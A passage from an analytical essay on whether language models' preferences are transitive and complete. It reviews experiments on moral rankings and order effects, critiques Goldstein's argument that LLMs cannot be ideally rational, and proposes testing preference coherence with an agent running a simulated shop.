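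The models did much worse when Wasson and colleagues asked them about moral wrongs. The team tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning off. In each prompt, they described two violations of different principles, such as loyalty or care for people's bodies, and asked which was morally worse. A full set covered all 21 pairs of the seven principles. Each model completed one set for every combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, which made 60 sets.

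In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers formed a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin tosses would produce one in about one set in 400, so chance does not explain this result. But the model gave at least 90 per cent probability to the answer that fitted the ranking in every pair in only eight sets. Only 13 sets satisfied the mixture model. GPT-5.2 produced a single ranking most often, in ten of its 12 sets.

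Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or which comparisons violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. These are judgements about what is worse, so Broome could say that the models are inconsistent, as people can be. But to predict Grok's next answer, one would need to know the order of the descriptions as well as their content.

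### How the method shapes the answer

Suppose a model always picks the first option, whatever it is. Its score would depend almost entirely on how the researchers handled order.

| Study | Treatment of order | How the model would score |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | They add up both orders. | It satisfies both conditions. |
| Ajayi and colleagues | They add up both orders. | All its curves pass, because they are flat. |
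| Wang and colleagues | They use one random order per pair. | About a quarter of its triples form cycles, as with coin tosses. |
| Wasson and colleagues | They test each order separately. | If the order of each pair follows one fixed list, it has a perfect ranking, which reverses when the order does. |
| Buchanan and Foster | They also offer one portfolio under two labels. | It scores zero on their test for effects of the label. |

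Temperature matters too. If the scores of two options differ by g, the model picks the better one with probability

q = 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)),

where τ is the temperature. With a gap of 1, q is 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature ¼. If the gap is the same for every pair among three options, the rate of cycles falls from about 20 per cent to under 2 per cent. At temperature 0 these accidental cycles disappear, and any that remain come from scores that change between prompts. So a rate of cycles at one temperature says little about the rate at another.

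Researchers can avoid random picks by reading the probabilities of the first token, as Wasson and colleagues did. A single question then gives an exact probability, but the test becomes much stricter than tests on people. A model that chooses X over Y and Y over Z with probability 0.501, and X over Z with probability 0.499, violates weak stochastic transitivity. Nobody could detect so small a violation in a person from 20 choices per pair.

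The moral judgements failed the mixture model in 47 of 60 sets, whereas the Illinois students' results failed it in only two of 54. This comparison can mislead, because the test on the students counted only violations too large to put down to chance. The first token also comes before any reasoning, so its probability may differ from that of the answer the model would reach after reasoning. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating this probability as a preference is an assumption.

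Averaging a language model's judgements makes them look more orderly. None of Gemini's 12 sets of moral judgements satisfied the mixture model, but their average did.

Fitting a utility function can also hide cycles. Wang and colleagues gave each task a score and estimated the probability of choosing one task over another from the difference between their scores. Because scores are numbers, the more probable choices in the fitted model are always transitive, even if the real choices aren't. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting cycles in the observed choices. The risk formula for portfolios also assumes transitivity, so a good estimate of β isn't evidence of transitivity.

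A more informative test is whether a fitted model predicts new choices. Ajayi and colleagues fitted one to 80 per cent of the pairs on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Knowing the step improved the predictions on about 95 per cent of ladders. For the base version of GLM-4.5, it improved them on 99 per cent of ladders, even though only 10.1 per cent of that model's curves never fell. So a utility function can predict a model's choices fairly well and still miss many contradictions.

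### What the tests say about completeness

None of these results establishes whether models have preferential gaps. Buchanan and Foster define completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on offer, so a model with a gap between two portfolios would still get a perfect score if it always answered "A" or "B". The measure shows whether a model follows the instructions, not whether its preferences are complete. Forcing a choice makes completeness trivial to satisfy, as it does in experiments on people.

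Wasson and colleagues also discouraged other answers by telling the models to reply with only a number. Gemini gave words such as "Both" or "Neither" a probability of less than 0.1 per cent. We can't infer from this that Gemini ranked every pair of wrongs, because the prompt didn't allow it to say that it hadn't.

The ladders could provide better evidence, because each step improves an option slightly. Suppose a model chooses step 4 over the playground half the time. If it prefers step 5 to step 4 but still chooses step 5 over the playground only half the time, its preferences seem to have a gap, because a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. A model that always picked the first option in the playground comparisons would produce the same figures, so an experimenter would have to examine each order separately.

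### Goldstein's argument

Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the design of language models guarantees that they have intransitive preferences, and that no experiment is needed to show this. He assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they reflect one consistent view of what the sentences mean. For preferences, such a model gives each possible ranking a probability and uses the same probabilities for every question. He also assumes that the model is uncertain which ranking is right.

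Suppose it gives these probabilities to four rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| BCA | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| CAB | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| CBA | 0.2 | B | C | C |

The program chooses A over B with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and it chooses B over C and C over A with the same probability. If it always takes the most probable answer, its choices form a cycle, and someone could charge it a small price for each swap. Goldstein contrasts this with an agent that works out the value of each action and takes the best one. The model instead finds the most likely continuation of a text, a task with a different structure.

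The example is correct and shows the same effect Condorcet found in voting. But uncertainty about the ranking doesn't guarantee a cycle. If one ranking has a probability above ½, the most probable answers all follow it. Even if no ranking does, there may be no cycle. With probabilities of 0.4 for ABC, 0.3 for ACB and 0.3 for BAC, the model chooses A over both B and C, and B over C.

Goldstein adds that if the program picks answers at random, two possible rankings are enough for a cycle. That is true of ABC and BCA, but not of ABC and ACB, because both put A first. A then wins every comparison it is in, so no cycle can form.

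The measurements also count against his account of where incoherence comes from. A language model of the kind he describes always satisfies the mixture model, because its choice probabilities come from a mixture of rankings. Any failure should therefore be of weak stochastic transitivity. But ten of the 11 violations in the Llama study were of the mixture model, as were 47 of the failures in the moral judgements, compared with 24 of weak stochastic transitivity. In those cases the assumption of semantic coherence is false. The order effects are also evidence against it, since swapping two descriptions doesn't change what the question means.

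The most probable answers don't always form cycles either. They were nearly always transitive for portfolios, and they gave a complete ranking in 36 of the 60 moral sets. Goldstein can fairly reply that a model falls short of ideal rationality if it has even one cycle or lacks semantic coherence, but people also fall short of it. His argument doesn't show how common these failures are, and he leaves that question to future research.

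The rate matters for his further suggestion that incoherence may prevent language models from having beliefs and desires. He accepts, much as Davidson did, that an agent can have both despite some local failures of coherence. But he thinks that human errors distort an underlying set of preferences, whereas token probabilities fully explain a language model's choices. This contrast isn't decisive, because a complete account of a person's neurons might also explain all of her choices, and we could still describe her as preferring tea to coffee.

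Goldstein's argument applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and a capable model could keep its later answers consistent with them. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts only as long as the conversation. A model could have cyclic preferences across conversations even if its preferences within each conversation were coherent.

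### From single answers to long tasks

Each of these results is a rate for a particular model, asked in a particular way about a particular kind of option. GPT-5.2 had a single ranking in 10 of 12 sets of moral judgements when researchers read its first token with reasoning off. That doesn't establish how often its choices would form cycles with reasoning on, or when choosing between suppliers. Under one method, Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 43 per cent on one subject and 93 per cent on another, so such an extrapolation could be far off.

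Unlike a model that answers separate questions, an agent that works on a task for hours keeps a record of what it has done, and its earlier choices affect what it writes next. It may stick to a bad early choice, or notice an inconsistency and correct it, so one can't multiply failure rates for single answers to find the rate for a long task. Wang and colleagues went further than most by making models do the tasks they chose, but each choice was still between just two tasks.

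A more direct test could have an agent run a simulated shop for several hundred steps. The agent would hold one of three delivery contracts and could sometimes pay a small fee to swap it for another. The researchers would decide beforehand which features made contracts count as different options, so that they couldn't split one option into several afterwards. They would repeat the offers in different orders, both within a run and in fresh runs.

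Cycles within a run would cost the agent money, and the researchers could see whether it stopped paying once the loss appeared in its records. No single run would lose money this way if the cycles appeared only between runs, though an owner whose copies all traded from one account still might. If the agent kept whichever contract it started with, even when the alternative was slightly discounted, it might have a preferential gap. The researchers would have to rule out a general reluctance to change, perhaps by offering the agent a slightly better version of the contract it already held.

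Researchers would also need to track the agent's beliefs. In the experiments on gambles, the prompts stated the probabilities, but an agent running a shop has to estimate for itself how often a supplier delivers late. If it switches back to an old contract after two late deliveries, it may have revised its estimate rather than contradicted itself. In a simulation, the researchers could hold the suppliers' records constant and ask for the agent's estimates before each offer.

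Finally, researchers could test whether preferences from training last through a long task. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have specific levels of risk aversion, and its choices between portfolios closely matched the targets. The same model could run the shop and choose between a cheap, unreliable supplier and a more expensive, reliable one. If its attitude to risk stayed the same from the first week to the last, that would support using measurements on single questions to predict what such an agent does.
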